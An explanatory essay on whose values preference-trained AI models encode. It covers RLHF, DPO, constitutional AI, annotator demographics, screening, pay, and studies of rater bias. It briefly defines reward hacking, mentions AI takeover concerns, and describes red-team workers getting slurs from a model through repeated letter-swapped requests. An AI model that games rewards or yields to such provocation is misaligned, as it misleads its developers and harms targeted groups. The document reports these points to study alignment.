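# Whose Values Preference-Trained AI Models Encode: The AI Ethics Critiques and What Alignment Research Took from Them

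## Preference training and the two research communities that study it

In preference training, the developer of an AI assistant collects judgments about which of two answers is better, then adjusts a language model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nearly every widely used chatbot has gone through some form of preference training. Since somebody has to make the judgments, researchers have asked whose values the finished models reflect. Most of those researchers belong to one of two communities, which use "alignment" to mean rather different things.

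Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to move an elderly parent into a care home. Answer A is that children owe their parents care at home if they can possibly manage it. Answer B is that the choice belongs to the family, and it covers cost, safety and what the parent wants. An annotator (a person paid to compare, rate or write model answers) chooses B, and the developer stores the question, both answers and the choice. The stored record is the same whether the annotator liked B's values, found B clearer or thought A sounded preachy. Later, training on this record makes the model very slightly more likely to give answers like B. This affects everyone who asks about ageing parents, and probably some people who ask about family duty in general, because models generalize from their training examples.

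### From text predictor to assistant

The process starts with a base model, which a developer trains only to predict text from a huge collection of human writing. Given the care-home question, a base model might answer it or might continue with three similar questions, as on a forum page. It has learned from text expressing many views on family duty but has no settled way of responding. It also tends to reproduce the harmful and biased patterns in its data, as Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

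The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which annotators or other models write example answers and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. Values already enter here, because somebody has to decide what a good answer about care homes looks like. But good examples are slow to write. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) attribute the usefulness of RLHF to the fact that, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one.

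The developer has the SFT model generate several answers to each of many questions, and annotators compare or rank them. Where several annotators have judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. If it scores A above B on the care-home question, the training procedure adjusts it to raise B's score relative to A's. The developer needs a reward model because the final step produces more answers than people could read, and a trained reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

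In that final step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Without it, the language model tends to produce badly written answers that still get high scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same stored comparisons to adjust the language model directly, without a reward model. It makes B more probable relative to A, again with a restraint on drift. The annotators' job does not change, so most questions about whose judgments count apply to DPO as much as to RLHF. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of annotators, often guided by written principles, so those questions apply to the people who wrote the principles and trained the judging model.

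The annotator's role is less clear than the mechanics. Coyne separates three possible roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority as representatives of the public, so that their verdict binds the designers to a degree even when the designers disagree. Coyne finds all three in published work, generally without anyone defending the choice or even noticing it.

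If annotators merely extend the company's judgment, a model's preference for B reflects the company's view of family duty, and an annotator who prefers A has made a mistake. But if they speak for the public, the developer needs a random or representative group of annotators rather than a convenient pool of contractors.

### Two communities and one word

Fairness and sociotechnical research, often called AI ethics, studies bias, accountability and the social setting in which people use AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces its roots to critical theory, science and technology studies, and applied ethics. Its two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both began in 2018, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh,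 2026). Typical papers deal with discrimination in automated decisions, facial recognition, data taken without consent, or the treatment of the crowdworkers who label data. Some prominent figures started inside the large companies. *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how Timnit Gebru joined Google in 2018 hoping to change it from within and, after a very public dismissal, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

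Alignment research grew out of a different worry, that machines far more capable than people might pursue goals that people did not share. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both raised this concern. Roytburg and Miller credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning it into a technical agenda. The problems in that paper included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system on tasks that people cannot easily check.

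The two communities also have different institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes an AI safety community that originated in effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and grew through web forums, career advising, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled their sample in 2025, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety, and they note that the newest work often appears first in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong. Some researchers collaborate across the two communities, but Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five collaborations stay within one.

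Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three meanings of "AI alignment" in use. The phrase first appeared around 2016 in work on what they call takeover avoidance, where a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. Machine learning researchers then used it for task reliability, where an aligned system does what its developers or users want. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, used the word this way when it called untruthful, toxic or unhelpful models "not aligned with their users". Under the third meaning, which they call social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends in the settings where people use it.

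A sociotechnical researcher could call a chatbot misaligned if it gave every user answer B, because it would nudge an enormous number of families toward one view of what children owe their parents. The researcher could say this even if the chatbot did exactly what its developer asked and posed no danger of seizing control. Roytburg and Miller describe alignment in this tradition as asking whose values and interests an objective represents, rather than making a system follow an objective somebody has already chosen.

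Jha and colleagues add that the goals can conflict. Researchers worried about misinformation want models that hallucinate less, but those worried about AI takeover may object that this makes models more competent without making them safer. So some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had unlimited funding.

### Why some alignment researchers put "whose values?" second

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI and an originator of RLHF, proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018). An AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns only motives. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned despite the mistake, and learning about the oranges would make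 it more useful but no more aligned.

Christiano wrote in the post that alignment in this sense is "not the problem of figuring out which thing is right." He excluded this and other problems because he thought many of them were much less urgent and expected them to need totally different techniques. These reasons concern priority and division of labor, and don't imply that the excluded questions are unimportant. He had no strong view on whether the problem he had defined should be called "alignment", but thought it needed its own name. He also conceded that "what H wants" is even murkier than "trying", and considered clarifying it part of the work. By 2021, in an interview on the podcast AXRP, he was using the more specific term "intent alignment".

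The definition assumes a single operator, H, but preference training involves several people who could fill that role. The care-home question has at least three candidates: the company that trains the model, the annotator who clicked, and the user who asked. A system could try hard to do what one of them wants while ignoring the other two. Alignment researchers noticed this problem themselves. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observed that most technical discussion assumed one person and one agent, and called for serious thought about alignment with a whole society. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made a similar complaint to the community in a 2022 forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* He argued that if people are not aligned with each other, no system can easily align with "humans in general". In *Aligned with Whom?*,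 Korinek and Balwit split the problem into direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, and social alignment, with the interests of everyone it affects.

The other argument for putting "whose values?" second is about survival. If developers cannot reliably give a very capable system any goal they choose, it will end up pursuing something nobody chose. It would serve neither the company's values, nor the annotators', nor those of the people the annotators left out. On this view, arguing over which values to install is premature until somebody knows how to install any. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky dismisses trolley problems as uninteresting and writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He explicitly asks only for a system that doesn't kill everybody, rather than one that matches human values exactly, and says the field is not on course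 to achieve even this lower goal.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), writes that people who think this way hear the question "aligned with whom?" as "monkey politics" in the face of a common threat. He has some sympathy for them, because the question can be divisive and won't matter if everyone is dead. But he also applies one of Yudkowsky's premises to humans. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, so a powerful optimizer with slightly wrong goals would produce a nearly worthless future. Humans also differ in their values, sometimes by a lot. If slight differences are ruinous, it matters enormously which humans the system takes after. If differences between humans are not ruinous, that is some evidence that an imperfectly trained AI need not be either. Carlsmith thinks a great many people's values would lead somewhere far better than the worst case.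 I read the argument as keeping survival the priority while making it much harder to treat "whose values?" as a separate topic for later.

The survival argument also fits future systems better than present ones. Preference training already steers today's chatbots, if imperfectly, according to somebody's judgments.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, introduced the standard terms for this division of labor. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he distinguishes a technical question from a normative one. The technical question is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to, and the normative question is which values to encode and who may decide. He argues against what he calls the "simple thesis" that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards.

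Gabriel argues that the choice of technique may narrow the choice of values. Reinforcement learning maximizes a numerical reward, so it fits naturally with moral theories that also maximize something, such as utilitarianism. It is less obvious how to get such a system to respect rights, which are supposed to hold even when breaking them would raise the total. Having a system learn from human behavior doesn't avoid the normative question, because researchers still have to decide whose behavior to use and whether to leave out people who are manifestly unethical. Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory.

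Preference training only partly supports the simple thesis. A developer can keep the pipeline, change the annotators or their instructions, and train a different model, so the same method can be used for different values. But the model is never aligned before it has values, because the comparisons that train it to behave like an assistant also train it to favor B over A.

Most attention has nonetheless gone to the technical half. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, reports this imbalance and warns that it could leave important parts of the process neglected. Within research on catastrophic risk, Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* similarly reports that the technical problem has a growing research program, while the normative problem "has received relatively little attention."

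### The complaint in the other direction

Many fairness and sociotechnical researchers think present harms should come before speculative catastrophes. They object that a focus on such catastrophes draws finite talent, money and public attention away from harms that are happening now, mostly to marginalized people. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. On this view, justice for those people is delayed until someone has dealt with a future risk, which may never happen. In a related 2023 editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson note that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harms from existing products. They call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate.

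Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, object to the project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, meaning a system that can do more or less anything. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific task but nobody can properly test one with no defined use, so promises to make AGI safe are empty. They trace the ambition to a cluster of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, whose norms they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive and lead to systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. If they are right, asking whose values a universal assistant should have wrongly assumes that there should be one, which a few companies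 have decided on everyone's behalf.

Some parts of this case could be wrong while others are right. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything about the people it covers. Even a correct genealogy would not show that the risk is unreal, since an idea with ugly origins can still be true. That objection does not refute the point about testing. The distraction argument is an empirical claim about where resources would otherwise have gone. It is consistent with companies funding one kind of safety while cutting another, but they might have made the same cuts anyway.

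Harding and Kirk-Giannini document a milder version that is easier to check. They collect statements that define AI safety mainly by catastrophe, including a 2021 research agenda that emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks" and the AI Alignment Forum's account of why it exists. Such definitions push work on bias, privacy and misinformation to the edge of the field, and the field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research. They also say that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. The question of who gets to decide is one of these, so it could remain at the margins even in the broader field they want.

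Alignment researchers and engineers reply with what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that critiques of whole social systems rarely translate into something a developer can implement. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" does not specify a change to the training data or the reward model. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't settle whether the critiques are correct. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with technologists, reports that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it moved toward numbers and automation, while work grounded in lived experience did not. This suggests that requiring tractable proposals can exclude complaints because of their form.

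The reply is also weaker against preference training than against most targets, because values enter the pipeline at identifiable points. Coyne lists four decisions every developer has to make: whom to recruit as annotators, what to ask them, how to check their work, and how to combine their answers. A critic who says that the annotator who chose B came from an unrepresentative pool is objecting to the first decision, and the developer can respond by recruiting different people and training again.

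## Who supplies the preference judgments

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published demographic surveys of the annotators who worked on their early RLHF models. The surveys were small and voluntary, and they can't show who compares answers for the models in use in late 2026. The papers that report them are still useful because they also explain how each company chose its annotators and what it told them to reward.

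### Who the annotators were

In 2020, OpenAI surveyed the annotators whose judgments helped train a model to summarize Reddit posts, an early use of RLHF on text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and released about 65,000 comparisons. Of the 21 annotators who responded, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and 43% were White.

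The paper describes the group as varied but "more likely to be White and American," without naming a comparison population. The group was very American compared with the world population, about 4% of which lives in the United States, but not especially White compared with the US population.

For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Nineteen answered a demographic survey. The reported nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Just over half of the respondents identified as Southeast Asian, but the results list no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshis may have chosen the closest option.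 The group was young, with nobody 65 or older, and all but two of the nineteen had a university degree. They worked almost entirely in English.

Anthropic recruited its annotators mainly in the United States. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes around 30 "select" annotators, who received the high-priority tasks, and a larger general group. About half of the select group came from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The company also tried Mechanical Turk workers from other countries, but stopped because their data looked considerably worse in spot checks. It did not study the difference systematically.

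| Survey respondents | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues, select group | Bai and colleagues, general group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 21 | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| White | 43% | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Black | not listed | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 5% | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| Women | 62% | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 43% (under 30) | 74% | 46% | 25% |
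| University degree | 85% | 89% | 71% | 64% |

Anthropic's general group mostly did red teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 US-based people who talked with a model and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two answers. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model to score harmlessness. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the participants' own sense of harm went more or less directly into the training data.

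The paper compares the red team with US Census estimates, reporting that 79% were White, against 75.8% in the Census, and that 66% had at least a college degree, against 32.9%. However, only 115 of the 324 red team members answered the survey, and the paper's table gives 82% and 64% for them. Adding the 28 select annotators from the other Anthropic paper produces exactly 79% and 66%, so the text probably describes the two groups combined. The same 115 respondents appear in both papers, so their samples are not independent.

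I suspect the small gap between 79% and 75.8% understates the skew, because the Census figure includes White people who are also Hispanic. Anthropic's survey listed "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish" as a separate ethnicity, and nearly everyone seems to have chosen a single option, so the closer comparison is with non-Hispanic White Americans, who were about 59% of the population at the time. About 19% of Americans were Hispanic, but only one of the 115 respondents chose that category.

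Headcounts also don't show how much each person contributed. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the red-team attacks, and because the survey was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether those 50 resembled the rest. Early on, roughly 20 annotators also accounted for about 80% of the helpfulness data. Even if a developer's annotators matched the Census, its reward model could still be trained mostly on the judgments of a few dozen people.

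Google also recruited annotators only in the United States for LaMDA, a dialogue model from the same period, and drew partly on its own employees. Bai and colleagues note that LaMDA's annotators rated each answer on its own instead of comparing answers. Google's researchers wrote the safety rules that the annotators applied, so a more representative group would have interpreted the rules differently without changing them.

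### Screening for agreement with the researchers

The people surveyed had already passed a selection process, which at OpenAI included a test of agreement with the researchers. OpenAI introduced this test in response to a problem in a 2019 summarization project. Annotators had preferred summaries that copied heavily from the original, and the model learned to produce summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

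Stiennon and colleagues responded by defining a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good. They put new annotators through paid training, where some comparisons came with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

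Choosing annotators who agree with the researchers is easy to defend for summaries, since an annotator who prefers a misleading summary has usually misread something. For InstructGPT, OpenAI applied a similar test to a far wider range of requests. Candidates ranked model answers and flagged sensitive text, which included political and judgmental material as well as toxic, sexual or violent material. Ouyang and colleagues compared these rankings and flags with their own. They also graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts, and asked for which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6 out of 7, but the final choice was subjective. For legal reasons, the company could not hire by demographic criteria, and the question about cultural groups partly made up for this.

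Suppose a candidate ranked answer A above answer B on the care-home question while the researchers preferred B. One such disagreement would hardly affect the candidate's score, but many would lower it, even if they came from different views on family, religion or manners. An agreement rate alone can't distinguish different values from carelessness. The 75% cutoff may also have been fairly demanding, since the 2020 researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

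OpenAI checked whether its selection of annotators had distorted the result. It hired more annotators from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and kept their judgments out of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the screened annotators did. OpenAI also split the training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training set.

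I take this as decent evidence that the model had not simply learned the quirks of a few individuals, but it is much weaker evidence about values. People with very different moral views can agree that a model that follows instructions is better than one that often doesn't. Only about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, and about 8% asked for opinionated content, so a disagreement about family duty would barely change an overall preference rate. The unscreened annotators also came from the same labor market.

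Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose annotators who wrote well and had varied, sophisticated conversations with the model, conjecturing that they would also be better judges, rather than filtering them by agreement with the researchers. These annotators agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. But on a sample of about 320 comparisons, the reward model trained on the annotators' choices matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the annotators did, perhaps because training averaged out individual mistakes. On that sample, at least, Anthropic didn't need an agreement test to get a reward model that roughly matched its researchers' judgments, though the researchers had still decided what counted as sophisticated.

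There is also some evidence that strict filtering of annotators gains little. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the annotators who agreed with them least, but this did not improve the reward model's accuracy. The annotators had already passed an initial screening, so the result doesn't show that a developer could skip screening altogether.

### OpenAI's answer to "Who are we aligning to?"

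Ouyang and colleagues use this question as a section title in their paper. They answer that the procedure aligned the model with a specific group of people rather than with any broader notion of human values. They list the annotators first, because the annotators wrote the examples and made the comparisons. But the annotators' preferences depended on the instructions, on who gave those instructions, and on being paid for the work.

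The researchers, and by proxy OpenAI, were also a source of values, because they wrote the labeling instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that such hedging came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility, which would have reached the model through the annotators' judgments and the reward model.

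The instructions also required annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and to do roughly the reverse for the final evaluations. An annotator with firm views about that trade-off would have had to set them aside at one stage or the other. In borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told annotators to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. By that standard, even an annotator who agrees with A would probably choose B in the care-home comparison, because few people want a customer assistant to tell them their duty.

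OpenAI's customers influenced the training by supplying about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model and all of those used in the reinforcement learning stage. The model therefore got the most practice on topics those customers cared about. Customers' interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to maximize the time people spend on its platform. Annotators could not see where an answer would appear, so they could not correct for this.

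The customers who wrote the prompts were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI selected them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the list toward people in the company's networks. Even perfectly representative annotators would still have been judging answers to this group's questions.

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" does not claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences. It says that one system cannot be trained to match everyone's preferences at once, and suggests models that different groups could adapt to their own values. The project came from OpenAI's alignment team, and Paul Christiano, whose 2018 definition of alignment had set aside the question of which values are right, was a coauthor. So by early 2022 alignment researchers were making much of the sociotechnical critique about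 their own work, although they left the remedy for later.

### What is wrong with an unrepresentative pool

The right response to these surveys depends on the role annotators are meant to play. Coyne sorts the same papers by whether they treat annotators as extensions of the researchers, as evidence, or as authorities. OpenAI's projects mostly treat them as extensions. Anthropic's comes closer to treating them as evidence, because the company let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and chose them for the quality of their thinking. Coyne's example of annotators as authorities is jury learning, a 2022 method in which a practitioner decides which groups of annotators should determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions.

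If annotators extend the designers' judgment, Coyne thinks complaints about demographic skew are misplaced. A company that wants its judgment applied many thousands of times should expect annotators who resemble its staff. This seems right about annotators, but the complaint then applies to the company. Someone who objects that a chatbot's answers about ageing parents reflect Californian views will not be reassured to learn that the annotators reproduced those views accurately.

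If annotators supply evidence, the right mix of annotators depends on what the evidence is about. A developer who wants to learn what a community finds offensive needs a sample that roughly mirrors the community, and a group with one Hispanic member in 115 gives a poor estimate of American opinion. When the question is whether an answer would actually harm someone, a wide range of experience matters more than correct proportions, since a pool could match the Census on race, age and sex and still contain nobody who had ever lived in a care home. Coyne appeals here to standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given social position can often see harms that outsiders miss.

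The fault is more basic if annotators are supposed to have authority. Nobody elected them, and the public did not agree to follow their decisions. Coyne argues that their only claim to speak for the public is that they are a random or representative sample of it. Even a representative sample would not be enough, because the developer must also agree to be bound by the result. If a company recruits a perfect cross-section of the public and then removes the members who disagree with its researchers, it takes away the independence that gave the group its authority.

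InstructGPT combined several of these aims. OpenAI wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which suggests that their judgments were meant as evidence about communities, but it selected them partly for agreement with its own staff. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat. Coyne's framework also allows a more charitable reading, in which the researchers' preference was for annotators to track what various groups find offensive. But then agreement with the researchers is a poor test, since it works only if the researchers already know what offends each group.

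Coyne also describes a failure called misattribution, where a company presents annotators as independent experts or public representatives while keeping control of what they decide. The annotators then appear partly responsible for harmful outputs, though most of the responsibility remains with the company. OpenAI largely avoids this problem by stating in its paper that the researchers' preferences were among those the model learned.

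Coyne recommends using different annotators for different kinds of question. He would let a company decide its assistant's tone, ask competent people whether a medication dose is correct, survey a community about what it finds offensive, and seek binding public input on political controversies. Reasonable people persistently disagree about the care-home question, and no independent standard settles it. On Coyne's account, the company can therefore either openly give its own view (extension) or let a representative group decide (authority). Treating the annotator's choice of A as a measurement error would be a mistake. The scheme would require several sets of annotators and instructions, and Coyne leaves open how to weigh their results against each other.

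### Pay and working conditions

The developers' own papers mostly report satisfied annotators. In a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 17 of 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. About a third found the work repetitive. The respondents had passed the screening, still worked on the project, and were answering a survey from the company that hired them, so one would expect fairly positive answers even though the survey was anonymous.

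Ganguli and colleagues report that Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five red-team conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn at least $15 to $19 an hour, at a time when California's minimum wage was $15. Upwork workers got $20 an hour. Because the task involved provoking hateful or violent text, the researchers consulted content-moderation professionals, warned workers in advance and let them choose topics they could tolerate. In surveys and informal feedback, workers generally reported enjoying the task and feeling few negative emotions.

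Journalists found much worse conditions further down the supply chain. In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI's contractor Sama had employed people in Kenya to label graphic descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm, for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Their labels helped train a filter that detects toxic text. This work differs from choosing between two assistant answers, so the InstructGPT survey doesn't contradict the TIME report, and neither represents annotation work as a whole. But the filter also affected which outputs users saw, so the judgments of the workers in Kenya helped shape the product too.

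Pay is mainly a question of fair treatment, but it also affects whose preferences end up in the data. In Anthropic's select group, Upwork workers earned an hourly rate and Mechanical Turk workers earned a fee per task. According to Bai and colleagues, the Mechanical Turk half usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons, because its members took on more work and the fee rewarded quick conversations. Some red-team workers saved time by asking the model for an insulting term that began with a given letter and was aimed at a given group of people, then repeating the request with a different letter or group. A reward model trained on such data gives extra weight to the preferences of people who work fast, whatever their values are.

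### When a language model makes the comparisons

With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, which removes most of this labor and costs far less than paying people. Coyne notes that early studies found its benchmark results as good as RLHF's or better. The best-known version is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022.

In constitutional AI, the developer first writes a list of principles in ordinary language, such as preferring the less harmful answer. The model then answers a set of provocative requests, critiques each answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the tuned model produces pairs of answers to new requests, and a judging model chooses between them according to a principle. The developer trains the reward model on those choices and then runs reinforcement learning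 as usual. In Anthropic's original version, the AI judged only harmlessness, and human annotators still compared answers for helpfulness.

Whoever writes the principles has considerable influence. The developer wrote them in the original method, though Anthropic and others later tried principles chosen with public input. The writers' influence depends on how specific the principles are. A principle that assistants should respect a family's freedom to decide selects answer B, and a principle that they should uphold duties to parents selects A. If the principle is only to choose the wiser answer, the choice depends on how the judging model interprets "wiser". Coyne makes a similar point about ordinary RLHF, where instructions such as "avoid harmfulness" are so general that they hardly encode the designers' preferences.

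The judging model's sense of a word like "harmful" comes first from the huge body of text it was trained on. Coyne therefore describes constitutional AI as a mixture in which the principles extend the designers' judgment and the model's reading of them supplies something like evidence. That evidence may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or both. If the judging model has gone through RLHF, its earlier annotators also influence the result indirectly, through the comparisons it was trained on.

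This makes it important to know whose judgments such models reproduce. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* using POPQUORN, a dataset in which 1,484 people of known gender, race, age, occupation and education judged texts. They took three human ratings for each of about 1,500 texts rated for offensiveness and 3,700 rated for politeness, then asked GPT-4o and Claude to rate the same texts on the same five-point scale. When the prompt describes no particular person, the group whose ratings a model matches best is, in effect, its default annotator.

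The researchers also told the models to answer as a person of a given gender, race, age, occupation and education. As a control, they used irrelevant descriptions, including a person's height, zodiac sign and house number. Any added detail may shift a model's answer a little, so a demographic description counts as having an effect only if it shifts answers more than the irrelevant ones do. Schäfer and colleagues found that gender, race and age notably influenced the answers, whereas earlier studies had found no consistent pattern. In one of those studies, by Beck and colleagues (2024), the wording of the prompt changed the answers more than the demographic details did.

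They also review work that bears more directly on the default. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that most models' subjective judgments were closer to those of White participants than to those of Asian or Black participants. Movva and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings of chatbot conversations with human ratings. The two matched reasonably well overall, but the dataset was too small to settle whether GPT-4 matched some demographic groups better than others. These studies tested general-purpose chatbots on rating tasks, not the judging models that developers use in training, which may follow detailed principles. Still, if a judging model shares the tendency that Sun and colleagues found, replacing mostly White annotators with AI feedback could leave the skew in place, and there would no longer be an annotator survey to reveal it.

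## Whether annotators' backgrounds change their judgments

A skewed pool of annotators distorts a model's values only if the missing people would have judged differently. If retired farmers in Vietnam chose answer B on the care-home question as often as young graduates in California do, hiring them would change very little. Researchers have tested whether groups judge differently mostly with ratings of offensive or unsafe text, not with the paired comparisons that train reward models. They have found that groups differ on average on some questions, but that a person's group poorly predicts their individual judgments.

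### Early evidence from toxicity labels

The issue first came up in toxicity detection, where developers train a classifier on posts that annotators have marked as offensive or harmless. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 labeled tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

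Classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern. One flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, but 9% of such tweets in White-aligned English. On a separate set of tweets from users who had stated their race, it flagged tweets by Black users about 1.5 times as often as tweets by White users. This second gap is evidence of bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect, which the paper says it assumes.

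These figures don't show whether different annotators would have produced different labels, but the paper's experiment comes a bit closer. Three groups of Mechanical Turk workers rated 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. The share of ratings that marked AAE tweets as possibly offensive to someone was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. About 75% of the workers were White, so a mostly White pool gave noticeably different answers when given more context. A developer could get a similar shift by rewriting the instructions, without hiring anyone new.

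Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two studies of annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In the first, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five were merely vulgar. The participants also answered questionnaires about free speech, tradition, racism and other topics. In the second, meant to resemble ordinary labeling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post.

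In the first study, beliefs predicted the ratings much better than race did. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (correlation −0.51). Black participants rated these posts slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations). Based on squared correlations, the belief scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation in people's average ratings, political leaning for about 14%, and race for at most 2%.

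Part of the belief result is almost true by definition. The scale measures denial of racial inequality, and someone who thinks racism is rare will see less of it in posts. But people of the same race differed in these beliefs, so balancing an annotator pool only by race would not control its mix of beliefs.

The study found no detectable difference between Black and White participants' ratings of the AAE posts, although the researchers had predicted one. It had only about 80 Black participants and could have missed a modest difference. In the second study, more conservative participants rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, but these associations were also small. The bias in the 2019 data therefore probably doesn't come only from White annotators misjudging Black speech, and replacing some of them with Black annotators might not have removed it.

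### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

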